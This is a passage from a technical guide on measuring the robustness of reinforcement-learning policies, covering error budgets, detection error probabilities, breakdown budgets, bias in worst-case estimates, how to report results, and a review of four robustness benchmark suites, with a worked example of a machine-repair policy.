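When measurements are unavailable, the tester can start from the manufacturer's tolerance. If a position sensor is accurate to within 5 cm, the budget is 5 cm per reading. But some data sheets give a standard deviation instead of a maximum, and a budget of one standard deviation would be too small for about 32% of readings if the errors are normally distributed. Tolerances also apply only to a working part under its rated conditions, so they do not cover a loose mounting or deliberate interference with the signal.

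A budget set only by a tolerance can be too pessimistic, because it lets every reading be off by the maximum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) studies uncertainty sets that combine hard limits on the transition probabilities and rewards with known averages and a limit on the distance from observed data. Combining these constraints makes use of both structural knowledge and data.

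Limiting both the size of each error and the average size also helps with the machine's sensor. With only a limit of 0.6 on each error, the worst-case value is −2. If the average size of the errors in each state is also at most 0.05, the worst-case value rises to about 7.34. An error must be about 0.5 to change the policy's action, so the average limit allows this on at most one reading in ten.

### Errors that the data could not reveal

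Another standard comes from economics. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose guarding against the models that are statistically hard to tell apart from the nominal one, which sets the size of the budget. A much larger error would probably have shown up in the existing data.

The detection error probability measures how hard it is to distinguish an alternative model from the nominal one using data. Suppose a data set is equally likely to have come from either model, and a statistician picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong one. It is 50% if the models are identical, and otherwise falls towards zero as the difference between them or the amount of data grows.

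Suppose the data are 100 steps of a working machine and the alternative failure probability is 0.2. Each failure is twice as likely under the alternative as under the nominal model, and each step without a failure is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 times as likely. If there are k failures, the likelihood ratio is

2^k × 0.889^(100 − k)

This exceeds 1 when k is 15 or more, so the statistician picks the alternative in those cases. The nominal model produces at least 15 failures 7.3% of the time, and the alternative produces 14 or fewer 8.0% of the time. The detection error probability is the average of the two, about 7.7%.

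If the tester allows every alternative with a detection error probability of about 10% or more, the failure probability can be as high as 0.19, which gives a budget of 0.09 and a worst-case value of 7.15. With 1,000 steps of data, the budget shrinks to about 0.026 and the worst-case value rises to 7.95.

For a larger model, the tester picks a trial radius and finds the policy's worst model within it. The tester then simulates many data sets from both the nominal and the worst model and counts how often the likelihood comparison picks the wrong one. The radius can grow if the error rate is above the chosen level and must shrink if it is below.

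Anderson and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the detection error probability that doesn't require simulation. For independent observations, one version sums √(p × q) over the outcomes, where p and q are the two models' probabilities, raises the sum to the power of the number of observations, and halves the result. For failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 18%, more than twice the exact figure. Using the bound with a 10% standard would allow a failure probability of 0.23 instead of 0.19. The worst-case value would then be 6.72, so a policy required to be worth at least 7 would fail only because the bound is loose.

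Economists use detection error probabilities to keep assumptions about caution realistic. Hansen, Sargent and Wang, in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use them to limit the parameter that controls how much their decision-maker cares about robustness, and Hansen and Sargent (2010) recommend this in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes a well-known application. One model could explain the high returns on shares only if investors had a risk-aversion parameter of about 50 or 75, which many economists found absurd. Later work attributed much of this apparent risk aversion to doubt about the model, and used detection error probabilities to judge how much doubt is reasonable.

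The 10% figure is a convention, and 5% or 20% would be equally defensible. The calculation depends only on the amount of data, not its contents. If the 100 steps had included 18 failures, the nominal model would already be doubtful, and a confidence region around the estimate from those steps would be the better choice. A tester whose nominal model is a simulator needs real data, since simulated data cannot reveal the simulator's errors.

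An error that is easy to detect can still do harm before anyone reacts. If a supplier switches to a weaker part tomorrow, the old records won't show it, and the first crash may come before the tenth failure. For rare events, the budget can instead be too large. An accident that the nominal model treats as impossible could have a probability of up to 1.6% per step and still meet the 10% standard with 100 steps of data. This limit reasonably reflects how little 100 steps can rule out, but the tester may know from the machine's design that the accident cannot happen.

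### Working back from the requirement

The tester can start with the value the owner needs instead of choosing a budget first. The breakdown budget is the smallest budget at which the worst-case value falls below that requirement. The tester must then judge whether an error that large is plausible.

For a working machine to be worth at least 7, the failure probability can rise by at most about 0.104, from 0.1 to 0.204, or by 0.153 with the faster repair crew. Whether a margin of 0.104 is enough depends on how much data supports the nominal estimate of 0.1. With a uniform prior and ten failures in 100 steps, there is about a 0.4% chance that the true probability exceeds 0.204. With two failures in 20 steps, which give the same estimate, the chance is 17%.

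The worst-case value never rises as the budget grows, so the tester can find the breakdown budget by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The slope at zero budget gives a starting point for the search, which is 0.09 for the machine. For a neural policy, an attack that pushes the value below the requirement shows that the breakdown budget is no larger than the attack's budget, but a failed attack gives no bound in either direction. A certificate that the value stays above the requirement shows that the breakdown budget is larger than the certificate's budget.

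The breakdown budget for one error depends on what the tester assumes about the others. If an attacker can also falsify the machine's sensor with probability 0.1 per step, the failure probability can rise by only 0.028 before the value falls below 7. When two quantities are uncertain, the tester therefore needs the whole boundary between the combinations the policy tolerates and those at which it fails.

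A single breakdown budget also doesn't show how quickly the value falls beyond it. For sensor errors, the breakdown budget is the same whether the owner requires a value of 8 or 0, because the value collapses once errors can cross the repair threshold. When the failure probability rises instead, the machine's value declines gradually. A policy whose value declines gradually beyond its breakdown budget is safer than one whose value collapses, and publishing the value at several budgets shows the difference.

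### The same radius or the same stress

A fixed KL radius allows the same changes in probability for every policy being compared, but the worst case may be a severe crisis for one policy and a mild one for another. Sakuma examined this in his earlier study of classical band rules. The width of the band determines how often a rule trades, and therefore how its costs vary between runs.

He applied the same stress scenario to every rule. In it, heavy trading and poor liquidity have a correlation of 0.4, whereas in the nominal simulation they are unrelated. The distribution of each stays the same. For each rule, he computed how much the stress raises the average cost, then found the smallest KL radius whose worst case raises it by the same amount. This is like searching for a breakdown budget, but with a target cost in place of a required value.

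He compared these radii with a fixed one, which he matched to the stress for a rule with no band at all.

| Market | Band width | Radius needed, as a multiple of the fixed one | Reserve at fixed radius | Reserve at fixed stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High liquidity | 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.0000871 | 0.0000885 |
| Medium liquidity | 0.5 | 2.29 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 |
| Low liquidity | 0.3 | 3.03 | 0.1287 | 0.1396 |
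| Low liquidity | 0.5 | 2.43 | 0.0593 | 0.0630 |

With a band of 0.3 in the low-liquidity market, the fixed radius corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21. This radius adds 12% to the average cost, while the standard stress adds 22%. A bank that used the fixed radius would set aside too little for the stress it intended to cover.

The mismatch follows from the first-order KL formula, which implies that a small radius has to grow with the square of the added cost per standard deviation. The stress adds about 1.7 times as much cost per standard deviation for the band of 0.3 as for the rule without a band, so the radius has to be three times as large.

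Fixing the stress, however, makes the worst-case search unnecessary for calculating the reserve. The tester chooses the radius so that the worst case adds exactly as much cost as the stress scenario, so the reserve equals the average cost in the nominal model plus the increase under stress. The search still shows which runs receive the most weight, but it does not protect against a scenario more costly than the chosen one.

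A fixed radius fits the definition of worst-case value better. All the rules trade on the same simulated markets, so one radius gives them the same set of alternative markets, and each rule faces the one that is worst for it. When Sakuma later tested learned hedging policies, he used one radius per market and acknowledged that this does not keep the stress equal across policies. A bank should fix the stress if it needs to know whether it could survive a particular crisis, and the radius if it wants protection against unforeseen changes.

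Either way, someone has to choose the number. Sakuma based the correlation of 0.4 on how closely the VIX, an index of market fear, moved with the illiquidity of a large American share fund between 2005 and early 2026. With three-year windows, the correlation in the most stressed periods was about 0.36, which he rounded up. Half-year windows gave between 0.46 and 0.55. In his sensitivity test, changing the window raised the matching KL radius from about 0.002 to as much as 0.0048.

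### Scaling errors to keep the task possible

The same size of error can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. A robot that loses its position for a moment in an open field can recover, but on a narrow bridge it may fall. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a January proposal for training, therefore adjust the size of the perturbation to the state. They require that a share α of the gap between the nominal and the worst-case return stays achievable:

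best return under the attack ≥ worst-case return + α × (nominal return − worst-case return)

With a nominal return of 100, a worst-case return of 20 and α = 0.6, the best return under attack must be at least 68, where "best return" means the return of a policy that has adapted to the attack. For a neural network that policy is unknown, so the method uses a reference policy instead. A second network estimates the reference policy's return for each state and perturbation size, and the attacker uses the largest size that meets the condition.

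Schott and colleagues first tried this on a fixed policy for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, with errors in the observations. Lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then continued training policies against such attacks. The policy trained with α = 0.6 did better at every perturbation size tested than policies trained with one constant size or with random sizes. Policies trained at one size were robust mainly at that size, so a test at a single budget can favour a policy trained at that budget.

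In an evaluation, choosing α largely determines the score in advance. If the tested policy is also the reference policy and the attacker's estimates are accurate, the policy keeps at least 60% of its gap when α is 0.6, however fragile it is, because a fragile policy gets smaller perturbations. The return under such an attack therefore cannot replace the worst-case value or rank policies fairly.

The size of the perturbations is the useful result because it gives a breakdown budget for each state, with the requirement set at a share of the gap. If the robot tolerates errors of 50 cm in the field but only 2 cm on the bridge, the owner knows that the bridge needs a better sensor. These figures are estimates, because the second network may be wrong and the attack chooses its direction using a one-step gradient. A stronger attack could show that the policy tolerates only smaller errors.

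A tester can also use the achievable return to check a budget before comparing policies. If even a policy that adapted to the errors could do no better than the floor, the comparison can't distinguish the candidates. The tester can then add a smaller budget for the comparison, but should still test the policies under the original one if errors of that size are plausible.

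## How to report the result

A robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing which errors the test allowed. If the only possible error is a machine failure probability 0.05 higher than assumed, the policy's worst-case value is 7.64. It falls to 6.49 if an attacker can also falsify the sensor reading with probability 0.1 per step and repairs can cost 0.1 more.

### What the report should contain

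A reader needs to know:

- which policy the tester scored, in which version of the simulator, from which starting states and with which discount factor
- each budget, with its units, the way it measures size, and the reason for choosing it
- the nominal value
- the worst value found at several budgets, with standard errors
- any certificate, and whether it covers the policy itself or a version with added noise
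- the breakdown budget for the owner's requirement
- how hard the tester searched, and what the attacker knew

If the reason for choosing a budget is weak, the report should say so. Andam and colleagues, for example, used the budgets common in earlier papers, which makes results comparable but doesn't show how large a real sensor's errors are.

The nominal value matters because a bad policy can have a small percentage loss. A policy that always runs the machine and ignores the sensor loses nothing to false readings, but its value is only 5.26. The policy that follows the sensor loses 12% when an attacker falsifies readings with probability 0.1, but its value is still higher, at 7.33.

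Search effort includes the kinds of attack, the settings tried, the number of runs per attacker and the computing time. *WMAttack* (2026) treats the choice of attack settings as a search with a limited budget. It starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, then adjusts its choices after each round according to the damage done, the resources the evaluation used and the variation between runs. For a search like this, the report should state the final settings, how many settings the program tried and which earlier results it started from.

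If the policy's input passes through a filter, the report should state whether the attacker accounted for the filter. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *ARB4WM* that JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the performance lost to attacks that didn't account for them. Much of this benefit disappeared when the attacks did account for the filter.

Publishing the raw results lets readers calculate other summaries. Andam and colleagues' software saves the exact command, the attack settings, the random seeds and the return of every episode. Their tables give interquartile means, but anyone with the saved returns can calculate the ordinary mean.

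### Why one budget is not enough

The ranking of two policies can reverse as the attacker's budget grows. The next table compares the machine's two repair crews when the attacker can falsify readings and everything else is exact.

| Probability of a false reading | Original crew | Faster crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.31 | 8.65 |
| 0.05 | 7.82 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.33 | 7.34 |
| 0.2 | 6.35 | 6.03 |
| 0.3 | 5.37 | 4.72 |

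The faster crew gets a broken machine running sooner, but each false alarm costs 0.5 instead of 0.2. The ranking reverses at a probability of about 0.102. A tester who used only a budget of 0.1 would report a tie, and one who used only 0.05 or only 0.2 would recommend a crew without knowing that the choice depends on the sensor.

Andam and colleagues found a similar reversal when they attacked learned Walker policies with Robust Sarsa at budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. The SA-Reg policy's lowest scores were 803, 410 and 107, while the Radial policy's were 543, 542 and 476. SA-Reg was ahead at the smallest budget and Radial at the other two. Their own method, Advis, had the highest score at every budget they tried, but its lead on Hopper fell from 640 points at a budget of 0.05 to 37 at 0.1, so a slightly larger budget might have produced a different winner.

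Some benchmarks reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average score over the range of budgets. This average doesn't show at which budgets the score drops. Suppose policy A scores 100 up to a budget of 0.025 and 0 beyond it, while policy B declines steadily from 100 to 0 at a budget of 0.05. Both average 50. If the real error is 0.02, A scores 100 and B scores 60. If it is 0.03, A scores 0 and B scores 40.

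The curve should include a budget of zero, the budget the tester considers realistic and at least one larger budget, with extra points near the breakdown budget. It should never rise as the budget grows, so if the search at a larger budget finds a less damaging attack, the tester should reuse the attack from the smaller budget.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Suppose 432 attackers all find the same attack on the machine's sensor, and it lowers the value to 7.335. The return has a standard deviation of about 1.35 between runs, so a mean over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.135. The lowest of the 432 means will be about 6.93 on average. An owner who requires a value of 7 would reject the policy because of chance errors if they used this lowest mean.

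With independent, normally distributed errors and equally strong attackers, the expected gap between the lowest score and the common mean depends only on the number of attackers:

| Number of attackers | Expected gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 432 | 3.0 |
| 2,328 | 3.5 |

Adding attackers increases the bias slowly. Running each attacker four times as often halves the standard error, and therefore the bias. The bias also shrinks if one attacker is much stronger than the others, because that attacker would have the lowest score anyway. The average over the worst 5% of attackers is also biased, but less so, and with a few hundred equally strong attackers it is about two standard errors too low.

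This effect could matter in the scores Andam and colleagues published. Their SA-Reg policy's lowest score on Walker is 401, and the returns used to calculate it have a standard deviation of 2,097. A mean over 1,000 episodes would then have a standard error of about 66, and the lowest score among 2,328 equally strong attackers would be about 230 points too low. The true bias is probably smaller because their attackers differ in strength. They do not describe rerunning the worst attacker on fresh seeds, which would have shown whether the bias matters.

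The remedy is to choose the attacker with one set of random seeds and score it with another:

1. Score every attacker on the first set of seeds.
2. Keep the attacker with the lowest score and freeze its settings.
3. Run the policy against it on new seeds, with many more runs.
4. Report only the score from the new runs, with its standard error.

In the machine example, 10,000 new runs would give a score close to 7.335 with a standard error of 0.014, and the policy would pass this attack. A tester who is disappointed by the new score must not switch to another attacker, since that would bring the bias back. When several attackers have similar scores, the tester can rerun the best ten on a second set of seeds and keep a third set for the final score.

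The new score is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value under one attack. Chance may have led the tester to pick the second-strongest attacker in the list, so the score may be a little above the value under the strongest. It is still an upper bound on the worst-case value, to within the standard error.

A search can also appear to progress by chance. If all attackers are equally strong, testing 400 instead of 50 lowers the expected minimum score by about 0.7 standard errors. To show that longer searching helps, the tester should plot the scores from fresh seeds.

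Comparing two policies takes fewer runs if both use the same random seeds, so that they face the same starting states and random events, such as gusts. Each policy still meets its own worst attacker. The tester subtracts one return from the other for each seed and averages the differences. Suppose both returns have a standard deviation of 500 and a correlation of 0.8. With 100 runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference is 32 with shared seeds and 71 with separate ones, so separate seeds would require five times as many runs for the same precision. The advantage disappears if the policies soon reach such different situations that the shared events no longer affect them in the same way.

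### What "near-worst-case" may mean

Authors call several kinds of number "near-worst-case", and each kind supports a different claim. The examples below come from the machine, the policy tested with 100 attackers, and the runs that cost 1 or 10.

| Figure | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Best attack found | "An attack within the budget lowers the value to 7.04." |
| Average over the worst attackers | "The policy averages 2,500 under the worst 10% of the 100 attackers tried." |
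| Reweighted estimate | "Reweighting these runs within a KL radius of 0.02 raises the mean cost to at most 2.48." |
| First-order estimate | "For small errors, the value falls by about 14.5 per unit of failure probability." |

The best attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case value, and the average over the worst attackers gives a looser one. Neither justifies a claim that the policy "keeps at least" a given amount. A reweighted estimate can be too high or too low, because it may include changes that no physical model would produce and it misses events that never occurred in the sample. A first-order estimate can also be wrong in either direction, so the report should give the largest budget at which the tester checked it.

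The words "at least" and "guaranteed" require an exact calculation or a certificate. If a certificate comes from simulated runs, its confidence level belongs in the same sentence. "Near" is justified only if the report also bounds the distance from the worst case, for example with a certificate just below the score under attack. Without such a bound, "worst found" is more accurate.

### Four test suites

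*RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), tests policies on six simulated robot tasks with errors in the dynamics. It varies one to three physical parameters, such as friction and torso mass, and runs each policy at every point of an evenly spaced grid, keeping the parameters constant during each run. It reports the lowest score on the grid as the static worst case, along with the average score. The suite can also apply outside forces to the robot's body.

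The ranges come from two earlier papers on robust training. Some are very wide. One of Ant's legs has a nominal mass of 0.04, and its range goes up to 3.0, which is 75 times as much. Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but its range is only 0.1 to 3.0, so the nominal model is outside the uncertainty set and the "worst-case" score could be higher than the nominal one. A tester who uses these ranges should add the nominal setting to the grid.

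Reporting both the worst-case and average scores is valuable because they rank training methods differently. On a scale where standard training scores 0 and a robust method called M2TD3 scores 1, training on randomly drawn parameters scores 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average. These scaled scores compare methods but don't show whether a policy meets a requirement, so an owner needs the unscaled scores, which Zouitine and colleagues give separately.

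They also warn that high variance often prevents firm conclusions. In the task where a humanoid has to stand up, M2TD3's worst-case score is 0.96 higher than that of training with random parameters, but the spreads over ten seeds are 3.32 and 4.1. If these are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7. On Ant, a lead of 0.94 has a standard error of only about 0.1. The spread over seeds measures variation between separately trained policies, which matters when comparing training methods, and more test runs of a single policy would not reduce it.

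Testing a policy on a grid of constant settings reveals little about how it performs when parameters change during a run. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) therefore reports three scores for each method, averaged over ten runs: the worst case when the parameters can change slowly, the worst case on a grid of constant settings, and the average over that grid.

*Robust Gymnasium* covers more kinds of error, with over sixty tasks and perturbations of observations, reported rewards, actions and the environment. Most of its published tests use random noise or preset changes, such as different gravity or a longer torso. In HalfCheetah, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. A standard deviation doesn't limit how large an error can be, so the results are not comparable with attacks under a budget of 0.1. With 17 numbers in each reading and a standard deviation of 0.1,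 at least one is off by more than 0.2 in over half of the readings.

The suite also lets any algorithm act as an attacker. In one test, a language model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state. On Ant, this lowered the return more than uniform noise from the same range did. The suite's usual score is the return in the environment where the policy is deployed, not the lowest return found by a search. Some of its tests also apply the perturbations during training, but only the tests that add them after training are relevant to a finished policy.

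Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, attack only the observations. Their tasks are landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. They run three gradient-based attacks at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes per budget. They report the area under the curve divided by the area without an attack, so 1 means no loss.

For policies with discrete actions, the budget limits the error in each number in the reading, while for continuous actions it limits the combined size of all the errors. A highway reading has 25 numbers, so a limit of 0.05 on each allows a combined error of 0.25, five times what the continuous policy faced. That policy's scores of just over 1 are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Another highway policy, trained with PPO, probably acts the same way whatever it observes. It scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every input filter,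 including a detector that replaces suspicious readings with earlier ones and cuts the continuous policy's score by more than 80%.

Several results also show that the searches were weak. A PPO landing policy scores between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, so the attacks helped it. Mohan and colleagues explain that this policy was poor to begin with and warn against reading these scores as robustness. For another landing policy, a one-step attack lowers the score to 0.793, while a ten-step attack lowers it only to 0.848. The step size may contribute, because each step is a tenth of the budget. An error that moves seven steps one way and three back therefore uses only 40% of the budget.

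Zhang, Tan and colleagues use the same step size for their ten-step attacks. They test agents that learn an internal model of how the world changes and use it to choose actions. The attacks alter camera images in 20 tasks, within a limit on how much each pixel can change. Besides random noise, they test five attack objectives, including making the agent's actions more random and lowering its estimate of the future return. They average every result over 20 seeds.

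One study rightly plots scores against the budget, but its summary table is far from a worst case because it averages over attacks. For the agent R2-Dreamer on robot-arm tasks, the average area under these curves is 0.612 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower scores mean more damage. This average includes random noise, at 0.873. The strongest single objective gives 0.468, which is itself an average of the one-step and ten-step attacks. The best objective also varies by task. Lowering the estimated return did the most damage in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, and making actions more random did so in 28. A worst-case summary would take the lowest score for each task and budget before averaging over tasks, and would rescore the attack that produced it on fresh seeds.

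A report must state how often the attacker can act, because this can affect the score. In tests of an attack that lowers the estimated return, R2-Dreamer scores 0.44 on four tasks when the attacker alters every image, 0.68 when it alters every second image, and 0.94 when it alters only every sixth. The limit on how much each pixel can change is the same in all three cases.

| Suite | What it perturbs | How it sets the strengths | Random or searched | Main results |
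|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RRLS* | Masses, friction, outside forces | Ranges from earlier papers | Grid search; trained adversaries shown separately | Lowest and average score on the grid |
| *Robust Gymnasium* | Observations, reported rewards, actions, environment | Chosen noise levels and preset changes | Mostly random; one language-model attacker | Return in the deployment environment |
| *RoAd-RL* | Observations | Five budgets from 0 to 0.05 | Searched, with three gradient attacks | Area under the curve, relative to no attack |
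| *ARB4WM* | Camera images | Several limits per pixel | Random noise and five searched objectives | Curves, and average area under them |

The main results of all four suites lack certificates and breakdown budgets. A tester can estimate a breakdown budget from a published curve, but the estimate will be too high if the attacks were weak.

### A report for the machine

The machine is small enough for an exact calculation, so its report needs only one table. The records and the contract are invented for the example.

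| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy | Runs the machine if the sensor reads "working"; otherwise orders a repair from the original crew |
| Score | Expected discounted return from a working machine, with a discount factor of 0.9 |
| Requirement | At least 7 |
| Nominal value | 8.31 |
| Dynamics budget | Failure probability up to 0.15 instead of 0.10. Reason: 15 failures in 150 recorded steps give a 95% upper limit of 0.15 |
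| Observation budget | False reading with probability up to 0.10 per step. Reason: 29 checks of a working machine and 29 of a broken one found no false reading, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.098 for each |
| Cost budget | Repair price up to 0.30 per step instead of 0.20. Reason: highest price in the contract |
| Errors not tested | Success rate of repairs, lost repair orders, destruction of the machine |
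| Worst-case value, one error at a time | Dynamics 7.64, observations 7.33, costs 8.17 |
| Worst-case value, all errors together | 7.40 at half of each budget, 6.49 at the full budgets, 5.60 at one and a half times, 4.72 at twice |
| Certificate | Same as the worst-case values, which are exact |
| Breakdown budget | 72% of all three budgets at once |
| Search effort | No search; solved the value equations exactly |
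| Conclusion | Meets the requirement under each error alone, but not under all three together |

The three statistical limits each have a 5% chance of being too low, so all three are correct at once with at least 85% confidence. For a neural policy, the attack score and the certificate would be different numbers. The row on search effort would then list the attackers, their settings and the seeds used for the final score.

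The owner could next run more checks on the sensor, which causes the largest single loss in the table. Its budget is large mainly because there were so few checks. If 299 checks in each condition found no false reading, the upper limit would drop to 0.01. The worst-case value with all three errors would then be 7.34, and the same policy would meet the requirement.
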